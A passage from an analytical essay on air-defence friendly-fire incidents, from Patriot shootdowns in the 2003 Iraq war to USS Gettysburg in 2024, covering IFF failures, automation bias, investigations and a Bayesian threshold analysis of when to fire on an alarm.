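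Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. American officials attributed the mistaken identification to the Tornado's transponder. Caplin (2004), a statement to Parliament by a junior defence minister, lists the transponder as one cause, alongside the broad criteria and rules of engagement that were "not sufficiently robust". The British explanation is more useful because transponders sometimes fail, and an air-defence system that fires on friendly aircraft whenever they do will eventually kill someone.

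The Board also criticised the planning of return routes, which had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The head of RAF Strike Command added recommendations that a controller query every aircraft's transponder after take-off, that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every kind of IFF failure, and that the forces review their doctrine to improve liaison and airspace coordination.

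### An F-16 fires on a Patriot battery

The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot received a signal that a radar was targeting him. He believed it belonged to an enemy missile system and fired an AGM-88, which is itself an anti-radiation missile. It damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. (CBS News dates the incident to 25 March, but Central Command announced on that day, a Tuesday, that it had happened on Monday.)

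The pilot's equipment correctly warned him that a radar was tracking his aircraft, but he was mistaken about whose radar it was. Riggs, who was with the battery, and the soldiers around him thought Iraqi mortars were shelling them.

Other pilots were nervous too. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews whose stress rose whenever they flew within range of a Patriot battery. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some crews released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, turned sharply to escape, and called airborne controllers to get the battery to break its lock. Nathan White, a Navy lieutenant who flew F/A-18s from the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

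### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, some units kept their systems in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before launching a missile.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, White and another pilot were near Karbala, flying back to *Kitty Hawk*. Intelligence officers had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads in that area, so the Patriot crews were on high alert. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's control centre, which also labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Riggs identifies the second battery as Echo Battery, and his sources said its display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's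 position.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) says Central Command found that these reports made all three groups of operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Agreement among the three groups was weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar would have been. The two batteries used the same kind of radar and much the same software, so both could be wrong for the same reason, and the control centre relied on what the batteries sent it.

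The tactical director, the officer in charge at the control centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. Riggs's sources said the missiles had launched before anyone could check the track amplification data.

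White radioed the other pilot that he could see the missiles and that they were tracking him. He turned, but they followed. Two PAC-3 interceptors, a new type designed to destroy its target by colliding with it, brought down his aircraft. The Navy told his father that it was probably over within four seconds. The Patriot crews celebrated when their displays showed that the target had been destroyed.

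Standby gave commanders a chance to check a target again before firing, but it made the last step easy to misunderstand. If any battery had a missile track and was in automatic mode, a director who ordered launchers to ready was also ordering them to fire. To use standby safely, the director had to remember the settings of equipment that other people were operating miles away.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery saw the other F/A-18's symbol change from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Alpha was further from the supposed danger and had more time. Its officers had orders to launch, according to Riggs's sources, but they waited to look at the flight data and did not shoot.

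The next day Echo Battery's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the control centre and had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The same crew had followed the software the night before. By now they knew about White, and 15 missiles at once may also have looked less believable than one.

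These details need some caution because Riggs had left Echo Battery before the shootdown and relied on sources he did not name. His Army sources also said the Tornado appeared on the display as a cruise missile, but the British inquiry established that the symbol was for an anti-radiation missile.

### What the radars detected

Central Command and Hawley disagree about where the false missile came from. In Central Command's summary, the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that the missile track came from electromagnetic interference and had nothing to do with the aircraft. The interceptors flew to where the missile should have been, switched on their seekers and found not a missile but the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

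Hawley gave a different account in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), where he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a tactical ballistic missile. This agrees with Central Command's account. He may have simplified the story then, or learned more before he wrote about it again in 2017.

Central Command's summary does not explain how Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a ballistic missile. A descending Tornado can resemble an anti-radiation missile, but a jet returning to a carrier should not resemble a ballistic missile, which is much faster and falls along a ballistic curve. The later version explains the error, because a ghost track would not have to resemble the jet.

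Other sources support the interference explanation. According to the Army's own history of the war, as described in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, electronic signals on the "cluttered" battlefield interfered with one another and could have contributed to the shootdown of the American fighter. Dozens of Patriot batteries were operating in the region, and John Pike, director of GlobalSecurity.org, said the Army had never trained with so many so close together. Theodore Postol of MIT suggested that some batteries had picked up radar signals from others and generated false targets. He also said that in two cases the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the friendly aircraft, which would fit Hawley's account of a seeker finding the jet.

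Postol thought the computers might have matched false targets with real aircraft nearby. This partly reconciles the two versions and would also fit Riggs's report that other friendly jets turned into missiles on the displays. Interference is probably the better explanation for the false track, but investigators may never be able to confirm it because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working that night. Soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

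The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the software misread a real aircraft, tighter criteria and a working IFF system could have saved White. If the track was a ghost, an IFF query would not have helped, because no transponder was at that position to reply. The Army would instead have had to reduce the interference between radars or limit the area in which an interceptor could search for a target.

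The two accounts also differ on the order to fire. Central Command's summary says the control centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley and Riggs describe an order to make the launchers ready, which had the same effect. The summary may have left out this step, which would make the tactical director's decision look more deliberate than it was.

### The disputed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. The board thought he had enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley disagreed and called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias. He thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders had encouraged.

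Central Command said in December 2004 that nobody would face discipline because none "was warranted". This does not contradict Hawley, since a commander can reject a board's recommendation. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, without explaining which ones. If so, the soldiers did not do exactly what the Army had taught them. After the Tornado shootdown, units had started putting launchers on standby, and under that improvised routine a crew could break a written procedure while doing what its commanders wanted.

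Hawley is probably right about the reprimand. The tactical director had only seconds after the launch to notice the mistake, find evidence that what several displays showed as a missile was not one, and abort. The order to bring the launchers to ready is easier to criticise, since an officer in his position should have known what it would do. But that was as much a failure of his training as of his judgement. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible and did not want anyone punished.

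### Nine Iraqi missiles and three friendly-fire incidents

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. None of those missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces.

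The Army preferred to describe Patriot's record as "nine for nine", and one of its colonels wrote that this should silence critics of the system's lethality forever. The record is good, but it covers only the missiles that Patriot engaged. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles. Of the 14 that Patriot did not engage, four were out of range, one exploded soon after launch, and some of the others were heading for places that did not need defending. Patriot shot down none of the cruise missiles, which fly low and can be hard to tell from aircraft. The ballistic missiles it hit were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991, though the board noted that their short range made them demanding targets in another way.

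Hawley counts 11 American engagements, two of which (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. CBS News counts 12 because it includes the F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to. Neither total seems to include the missile that a battery fired at a false track before the Tornado was lost, so the true number may be higher.

The Defense Science Board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three weaknesses. The first was Mode 4 identification, which had "performed very poorly". The board was not surprised, because the same thing had happened in many exercises, but it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The second was that air-defence systems did not share enough information. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft lacked the links and software to compare their tracks routinely, although people tended to assume that they did, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

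The third weakness was that the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and had taught operators to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. The board wanted operators to have more control over the system, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

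When MIT Technology Review asked Raytheon about the findings, a spokesman said that two of the main weaknesses went beyond Patriot. He quoted the board accurately but left out the weakness that concerned Raytheon's own product.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory reached a similar conclusion in October 2004. Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence, had prompted the work by asking how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team identified two causes. Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the system, and the crews then relied on the automation too much. The team called this over-reliance automation bias, which means following an automated aid even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

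That term fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. If Riggs is right, Echo Battery had figures available that would have cast doubt on the missile classification, but no time to open them. The crew that fired at the Tornado had very little evidence against the software's label, because the transponder was silent and their view of the airspace was poor. It would be unfair to say they ignored contrary evidence. Hawley's team also avoided putting too much blame on the crews, and traced their mistakes to choices that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

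### Changes after the war

The Air Force was the first to act after the loss of the F/A-18, taking over the authority to fire Patriot, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

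The Army later added a software control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, Patriot cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly agrees. Hawley considers this better than putting launchers on standby, because it prevents an automatic launch without the same drawbacks. Readying a launcher no longer amounts to an order to fire, as it did for the tactical director. But Weapon Safe would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had already decided to fire.

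The Army also accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley regards as perhaps the most important change. It gave the chain of command more oversight of decisions to fire and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training.

Training has been harder to reform. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper, conceded within months of the invasion that training problems might have contributed to friendly fire. The Army's board of inquiry said more bluntly that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. It criticised drills that taught soldiers to follow steps without thinking about what they saw, and the "blind faith in technology" of the system's developers and users.

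Hawley's team designed a course that gave operators repeated practice on difficult cases under expert instructors, and tried it successfully with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. The Army then let units buy more of the simulators but did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley thought mattered more. It also kept moving people between jobs before they had become expert, which takes several years.

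In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced something unfamiliar. He gave no figures or dates, so his claim is hard to check. Public reports by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) support his account of training but do not describe mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft.

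After testing the version 6.5 software upgrade, DOT&E found that Patriot's complexity had "exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". The Army finished testing version 7 in January 2013, and DOT&E reported that training "remains inadequate" for complex engagements, as it had been in the two previous tests. The Army had made the problem worse by transferring many of the test unit's experienced operators to other units shortly before the test.

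In the same report, the office repeated its request for Patriot to take part in large exercises with many types of aircraft and other air-defence systems. Such exercises would come closer to the conditions in Iraq than firing at targets over an empty range. The office also still wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, so that the Army could check its simulations. The Army had still not carried out such a test ten years after Patriot's software classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

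Version 8 was meant to make Patriot better at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones and easier to operate, according to Shephard Media's *US successfully tests Patriot system*. In its main operational test, Patriot engaged all five targets. DOT&E again found that training had not prepared operators for complex engagements. It put its full results in a classified report in April 2018, so public sources do not show whether the new software made mistakes like those of 2003 less likely.

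## Why air defences still mistake friendly and civilian aircraft

In 2003, Patriot's software counted the Tornado's failure to answer an IFF query as evidence that it was a missile. Air defences still treat a missing reply in much the same way. A correct encrypted reply is very good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the secret codes to send one. But friendly and civilian aircraft also fail to reply, often for ordinary reasons, so a missing reply is not strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

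### What a missing reply means

An operator sees an aircraft's reply only if several steps all work. The ship or battery has to send its query in a mode the aircraft can answer, using the current codes. The aircraft's transponder has to be switched on, working and loaded with matching codes. The reply then has to reach the antenna, and a computer has to match it to the right track and display it. A failure at any step looks the same to the operator, because no reply appears.

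These failures can originate in the aircraft, as with the Tornado's transponder, or with the battery interrogating it. Encrypted codes change on a schedule, so a battery that has not received the latest set will get no reply from a friendly aircraft, even if the aircraft's equipment is working.

An aircraft may also fail to answer an identification query because hills or the curve of the Earth block the signal, or because its own wing or body comes between its antenna and the radar during a turn. Such blockages often end within seconds, so it helps to repeat the query. But the operator cannot tell from the silence whether the signal was blocked or whether the problem is a dead transponder or wrong codes, which repeating the query will not fix.

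Airliners are the extreme case because they carry no military transponder mode and so never answer an encrypted query. An enemy bomber won't answer one either, so the lack of a reply doesn't distinguish the two. A civil transponder reply also proves little, so a crew needs other evidence, such as the aircraft's route, height and speed, or a call to someone who can see the civil radar.

A reply can mislead too if the operator attaches it to the wrong aircraft, as the identification supervisor did aboard *Vincennes*.

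### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for American retaliation. Shortly after six that morning, a Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from Tehran for Kyiv. About three minutes later, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired a short-range missile at it, then a second. All 176 people aboard died. Iran denied for three days that a missile had brought the plane down.

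In its final report of March 2021, Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board traced the mistake to the unit's radar. The unit had recently moved, and its crew had not properly realigned the system with north, leaving it 107 degrees off.

A misalignment like this rotates the whole radar picture. The airliner was climbing away from the airport on a normal departure, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. Iranian commanders said he believed he had found a cruise missile. However, the aircraft's distance, height and speed were still correct on the radar, and a steady climb at an airliner's speed is a poor match for a cruise missile.

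He tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Hearing nothing back, he judged the track to be a threat and fired. The investigators wrote that he had no authority to do this. Under the unit's procedures, an operator who could not reach the centre was supposed to hold fire unless ordered to shoot.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. It may have seemed that way to the operator, but the time pressure came partly from the error, since no missile was on its way and waiting would have done no harm. The operator could not have known that. The rule against firing without an order existed for this situation, in which the person at the console has one source of information and no way to check it.

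The radar detected a real aircraft and measured its distance correctly, so the main failures were in how people set it up and in the decision to fire. The crew could have caught the misalignment earlier by comparing the display with an object whose position they knew, such as another airliner leaving the same airport, which would also have appeared in the wrong place. The operator went ahead without the final check, a call to the coordination centre. The airliner broadcast its identity and position by transponder the whole time, but the unit was cut off from anyone receiving the signal.

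Iran was investigating its own armed forces, which is a reason for caution about its findings. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, had its own forensic team examine the evidence. In June 2021 the team reported finding no evidence of a planned attack, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that led to the shootdown, including their failure to close the airspace. If Iran had grounded civil flights for a few hours, its operators would not have had to tell an airliner from a missile.

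### Mode 5 and the shared air picture

For military aircraft, the United States responded to the failures of 2003 with better IFF and more data sharing. Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, uses stronger encryption and a signal that is harder to jam or imitate. One version also transmits the aircraft's position.

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes Mode 5 as the last check before a ship can fire. The ship automatically sends the target an identification query before any missile launch. If the target replies correctly, Eyer writes, the system will not let the crew shoot at it.

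This lock is valuable, but it protects an aircraft only if the aircraft's reply gets through. If the reply is lost, the lock does not prevent the system from firing on the aircraft as it would on an enemy missile. Mode 5 made a positive reply more trustworthy but did little to clarify what a missing reply means.

Shared air pictures were supposed to help identify aircraft that don't reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. Aircraft on Link 16, a data network that connects ships and aircraft, regularly report their identity and location. An operator who gets no IFF reply may therefore still see that the unidentified track is where a friendly jet reports itself to be. Another network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, lets ships and radar aircraft combine their measurements.

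In December 2024, an American cruiser in the Red Sea had all three systems and still shot down an American jet.

### What USS Gettysburg's crew saw

USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser like *Vincennes*, was in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* aircraft carrier group. On 21 December 2024, the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, a U.S. official said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident. The crew therefore had good reason to expect more missiles.

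The crew of USS *Gettysburg* had less reason to be confident about where their own aircraft were. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had returned three days earlier. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship took no part in planning the strikes.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the same 152-page report. The plan for the air wing's defence had not reached every unit, and Link 16 was down for about three hours. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. This so surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, that he called his superiors to object. When the last jets were returning, people aboard the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

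Two F/A-18s were in fact still approaching the carrier. *Gettysburg*'s crew had them labelled as "unknown" and then took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Just beforehand, the cruiser's crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar because a helicopter was landing on the ship and the radar could have harmed it. Eyer writes that one of the jets was misidentified when the radar picked it up again. This would be an easy mistake, because a new track near the ship has no history to show that it came from a friendly formation. A radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap in coverage, but it was having trouble with its radar.

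The IFF system was also faulty. The investigators found that it sometimes showed old replies, failed to display Mode 5 replies or did not match them with tracks from the shared radar network. According to TWZ, nobody had properly reported these failures up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know about them.

The crew's ignorance of the fault did more damage than the fault itself. A crew that knows its IFF is unreliable can give little weight to a missing reply and look for other evidence. *Gettysburg*'s crew believed that both IFF and Link 16 were working, so the lack of replies from the two jets looked like evidence that they were hostile. Eyer says the ships were also under orders that night to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such an order, a broken IFF display can lead a crew to fire on a friendly aircraft.

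### Who doubted the target

The cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first jet, which was equipped to refuel other aircraft, saw a missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet accelerated, and the other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind him. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

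By then, the strike group's lawyer had noticed friendly symbols where the supposed missile had been, and somebody had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Sailors aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. On the carrier, the battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That was a lot to expect, given how closely the second missile followed the first. The delay of almost five minutes is harder to excuse. A faster response could not have saved the first jet, but the ship might have fired at the third during the delay.

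Eyer writes that one operator aboard *Gettysburg* had received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, a woman announced over the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly but did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act.

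Eyer did not name his sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings, so these details are less certain than the official timeline. They fit the Navy's conclusion that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They also resemble events aboard *Vincennes*, where an officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner and nobody followed up.

Eyer's most worrying claim is that three kinds of messages were getting stuck in the same part of the Aegis software: Mode 5 replies, the Link 16 messages that give an aircraft's position, and identifications based on radar emissions. An operator would naturally treat these as three separate checks. But if one program could hold up all of them, the absence of all three was little stronger evidence that an aircraft was not friendly than the absence of one.

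The Navy has confirmed part of this. A senior officer told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

### The Navy's verdict

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and, aboard the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up persistently when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The official summary does not mention the equipment, although the full report describes its failures at length.

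The investigators found Hodges's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). But they accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation, and that his team had been unable to help him correct it.

This was a stricter standard than the one Fogarty applied in 1988, when he judged the captain of *Vincennes* only on the information he had used. *Gettysburg*'s investigators judged Hodges on all the information available to him, and thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. The newer standard gives captains a reason to find out what their subordinates know. It is also somewhat harsh on Hodges because, if Eyer is right, nobody had told him about the software faults on his ship.

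Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while Eyer calls his departure an ordinary change of command and says the Navy did not dismiss him for cause. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk the group had accumulated.

The automated system, the crew's interpretation of its output and the chain of command all failed that night. The system failed first, but the crew could still have checked by radio. *Truman* was bringing the jets in to land, and asking directly which aircraft were still in the air could have resolved the confusion. The crew would have had to ask quickly, because a real cruise missile would have left them little time.

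Like *Gettysburg*, a German warship in the Red Sea targeted a friendly aircraft by mistake, in this case an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in February 2024, according to a Business Insider article republished by Ubiratã Online. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned.

### An airliner over Grozny and three jets over Kuwait

Three days after *Gettysburg* fired on friendly jets, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight reached Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. Something struck the aircraft from outside. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died.

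Kazakhstan's preliminary report, published in February 2025, described damage by metal objects from outside the aircraft but did not assign blame. That October, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded a few metres from the airliner, and said that the Russians had been firing at drones. His admission did not explain why the missiles exploded so close to an airliner. If they were fired at drones, the missile crew may not have misidentified the airliner, and the failure was allowing it to fly through airspace where missiles were in use. As in Tehran, closing the airspace in time would have protected the passengers whether or not the operators misidentified the aircraft.

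The largest recent loss of American aircraft to friendly fire came in 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the U.S. campaign against Iran. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service data listing three F-15E fighters destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also calls it a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident. U.S. Central Command confirmed that all six crew members survived.

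Observers first suspected that a ground-based air-defence battery had shot down the three American F-15s over Kuwait. *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, from the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, relates that the Wall Street Journal's sources instead pointed to the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18. Video of one F-15E falling with its tail fins destroyed and its engines on fire fits this account, because a small missile fired from behind would be more likely to cause such damage. If the pilot used heat-seeking missiles, which do not need radar guidance, the American crews may have had no warning.

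Kuwaiti forces were on high alert. Iranian drones had entered the country's airspace shortly before, and one had killed six American soldiers at an operations centre in a commercial port. Many aircraft, missiles and drones were in the air when Kuwaiti radars detected the F-15Es, and someone judged the jets to be a threat.

The public evidence does not show who made that judgement or on what basis. Investigators set out to check whether the aircraft's IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned American routes and whether the two sides could communicate. Radar emissions and jamming might also have disrupted their communications. Until the investigators publish their findings, it is too early to blame a transponder, a controller or the pilot. It is also not clear that anyone skipped a check, since the Kuwaitis may have tried to identify the jets and failed.

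Laird argues in *The Solution for Fixing a Command and Control Failure* that the wider problem was that the coalition fought one battle from several unconnected air pictures, which created the conditions for friendly fire. He says the technology to connect them is already in production. He is probably right that allies who cannot see each other's tracks are more likely to shoot at each other, but *Gettysburg* and the jets it fired at belonged to the same navy and the same network. Connecting the Kuwaitis to the American air picture would help only if they could also tell when the connection had failed.

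## The arithmetic of acting on an alarm

*Gettysburg*'s crew fired on two friendly jets partly because they saw no IFF reply from either. Whether to fire on such evidence depends on how likely the threat is to be real, and on how likely it must be before firing is better than holding back. Crews don't calculate this when a missile appears to be approaching, but the calculation is short, and commanders can do it in advance when they write rules of engagement or configure a system.

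### How likely the threat is

Bayes' theorem, an 18th-century rule for revising probabilities, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one real threat for every four harmless cases, which is a probability of 20 percent. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a real threat before the alarm sounds, and they come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so it measures how much more often the alarm sounds when there is a threat than when there is none. The posterior odds are the odds of a real threat after the alarm sounds.

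The Defense Science Board reported nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq war, so the prior odds that a track was a missile and not a friendly aircraft were about 1 to 4,600. The board's public summary gives no rate of false labels, so the rates below are assumptions.

Suppose the software recognised 99 percent of missiles and mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900, and the posterior odds are about 2.2 to 1. Counting the labels gives the same answer, with about nine true and four false, so 68 percent of missile labels are true.

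| Assumed false-label rate | True missile labels | False missile labels | Share of labels that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 8.9 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 sorties | 8.9 | 410 | 2% |

Perfect detection would barely change these percentages, because friendly aircraft so outnumber missiles that the percentages depend mostly on how many aircraft are mislabeled as missiles. According to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, car designers have the same problem with collision alarms because collisions are rare.

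In the war, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, and the other nine, or 82 percent, were against real missiles. That is close to the 68 percent in the example, but it counts engagements rather than labels. The share of labels that were true was probably lower, because the software corrected some false labels and crews held fire on others.

The rate's denominator also matters. The board estimated that the 60 Patriot units in the region had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. A false-label rate of one in 10,000 observations, which might look excellent in a test report, would produce 100 false labels for every million observations.

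### How likely it has to be

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the loss from acting wrongly, and M the loss from wrongly holding back. Acting does harm only if the threat is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Holding back does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected loss is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

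M is the extra damage a country or crew suffers because it held back, not counting damage it would have suffered either way.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) attributes it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. With M in place of B and F in place of H, the two formulas are identical.

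The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, and is 50 percent if M equals F. If a ship's captain thinks that wrongly holding back would be ten times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft, he should fire whenever the probability of an attack is above about 9 percent. If he followed this rule in many cases close to the threshold, about 10 of every 11 aircraft he shot down would be harmless.

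A captain in the Persian Gulf in 1988 could have defended very different ratios. If he counted only lives, and took the 37 deaths aboard *Stark* as his guide to M and the 290 aboard Flight 655 as his guide to F, the threshold would be 89 percent. He could argue for a lower threshold on the grounds that a missile might sink his ship, that he owed more to his crew than to strangers, or that most aircraft he might hit by mistake would carry far fewer people. Two officers who agreed about the evidence could therefore disagree about whether to fire.

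We can also use the rule to test whether a ratio is believable. If 18 percent of Patriot's missile labels were true and M was ten times F, crews should have fired at every label. Over the whole war, they would have shot down about 41 friendly aircraft to stop nine missiles. That is worthwhile only if missing one missile is worse than losing 4.6 friendly aircraft, and it is hard to imagine any coalition accepting that trade.

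Milder actions have lower thresholds because F, the harm from acting on a false alarm, is smaller. When the Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines in June 1980, the false alarm wasted some fuel and effort, but a real attack could have destroyed the bombers on the ground. A probability of attack well below 1 percent could justify starting the engines, unless doing so was likely to alarm the Soviet Union, which would make F much larger.

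For nuclear retaliation, F is the harm from a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. M is mainly what the country loses by retaliating later and with fewer weapons, since launching immediately would not stop the missiles already on their way. If M is a hundredth of F, the president should not launch unless he is more than 99 percent sure that the attack is real.

M depends largely on whether the country's forces can survive a first strike. Common Dreams (2015), a news site, reports that American and Russian generals argue that both countries' forces can, and that the risk of launch-on-warning now "far exceeds its value". If a leader instead believed that waiting would leave him unable to retaliate, and thought this as bad as starting a war by mistake, his threshold would fall to 50 percent. A country can therefore make a false alarm less dangerous by making its submarines and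 chain of command harder to destroy, even without better sensors.

### How a reasonable decision can rest on a bad belief

A captain can use the threshold to decide whether to fire, given his estimate of p, but not to judge whether that estimate is accurate. Suppose that an unidentified aircraft approaching *Vincennes* during the gunfight had prior odds of 1 to 20 of being an attacker, and that a military IFF code and a descent towards the ship each multiplied those odds by ten. The odds rise to 5 to 1, or 83 percent, so with a threshold of 9 percent the captain should fire. These figures are invented, but they show how he could have reasoned.

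The ship's main system had recorded a civil code and a steady climb. If the code halved the prior odds and the climb then divided them by five, the odds would fall to 1 to 200, or half a percent, and the captain should hold fire. F, M and the rule are the same in both calculations.

Fogarty's finding that the captain acted prudently on the information he used applies to the first calculation, and does not settle whether the captain and his officers should have had better information. Crowe argued that the ship might well have fired even without the mistakes, which concerns the second calculation. With these invented odds, his argument would be right only if M were at least 200 times F.

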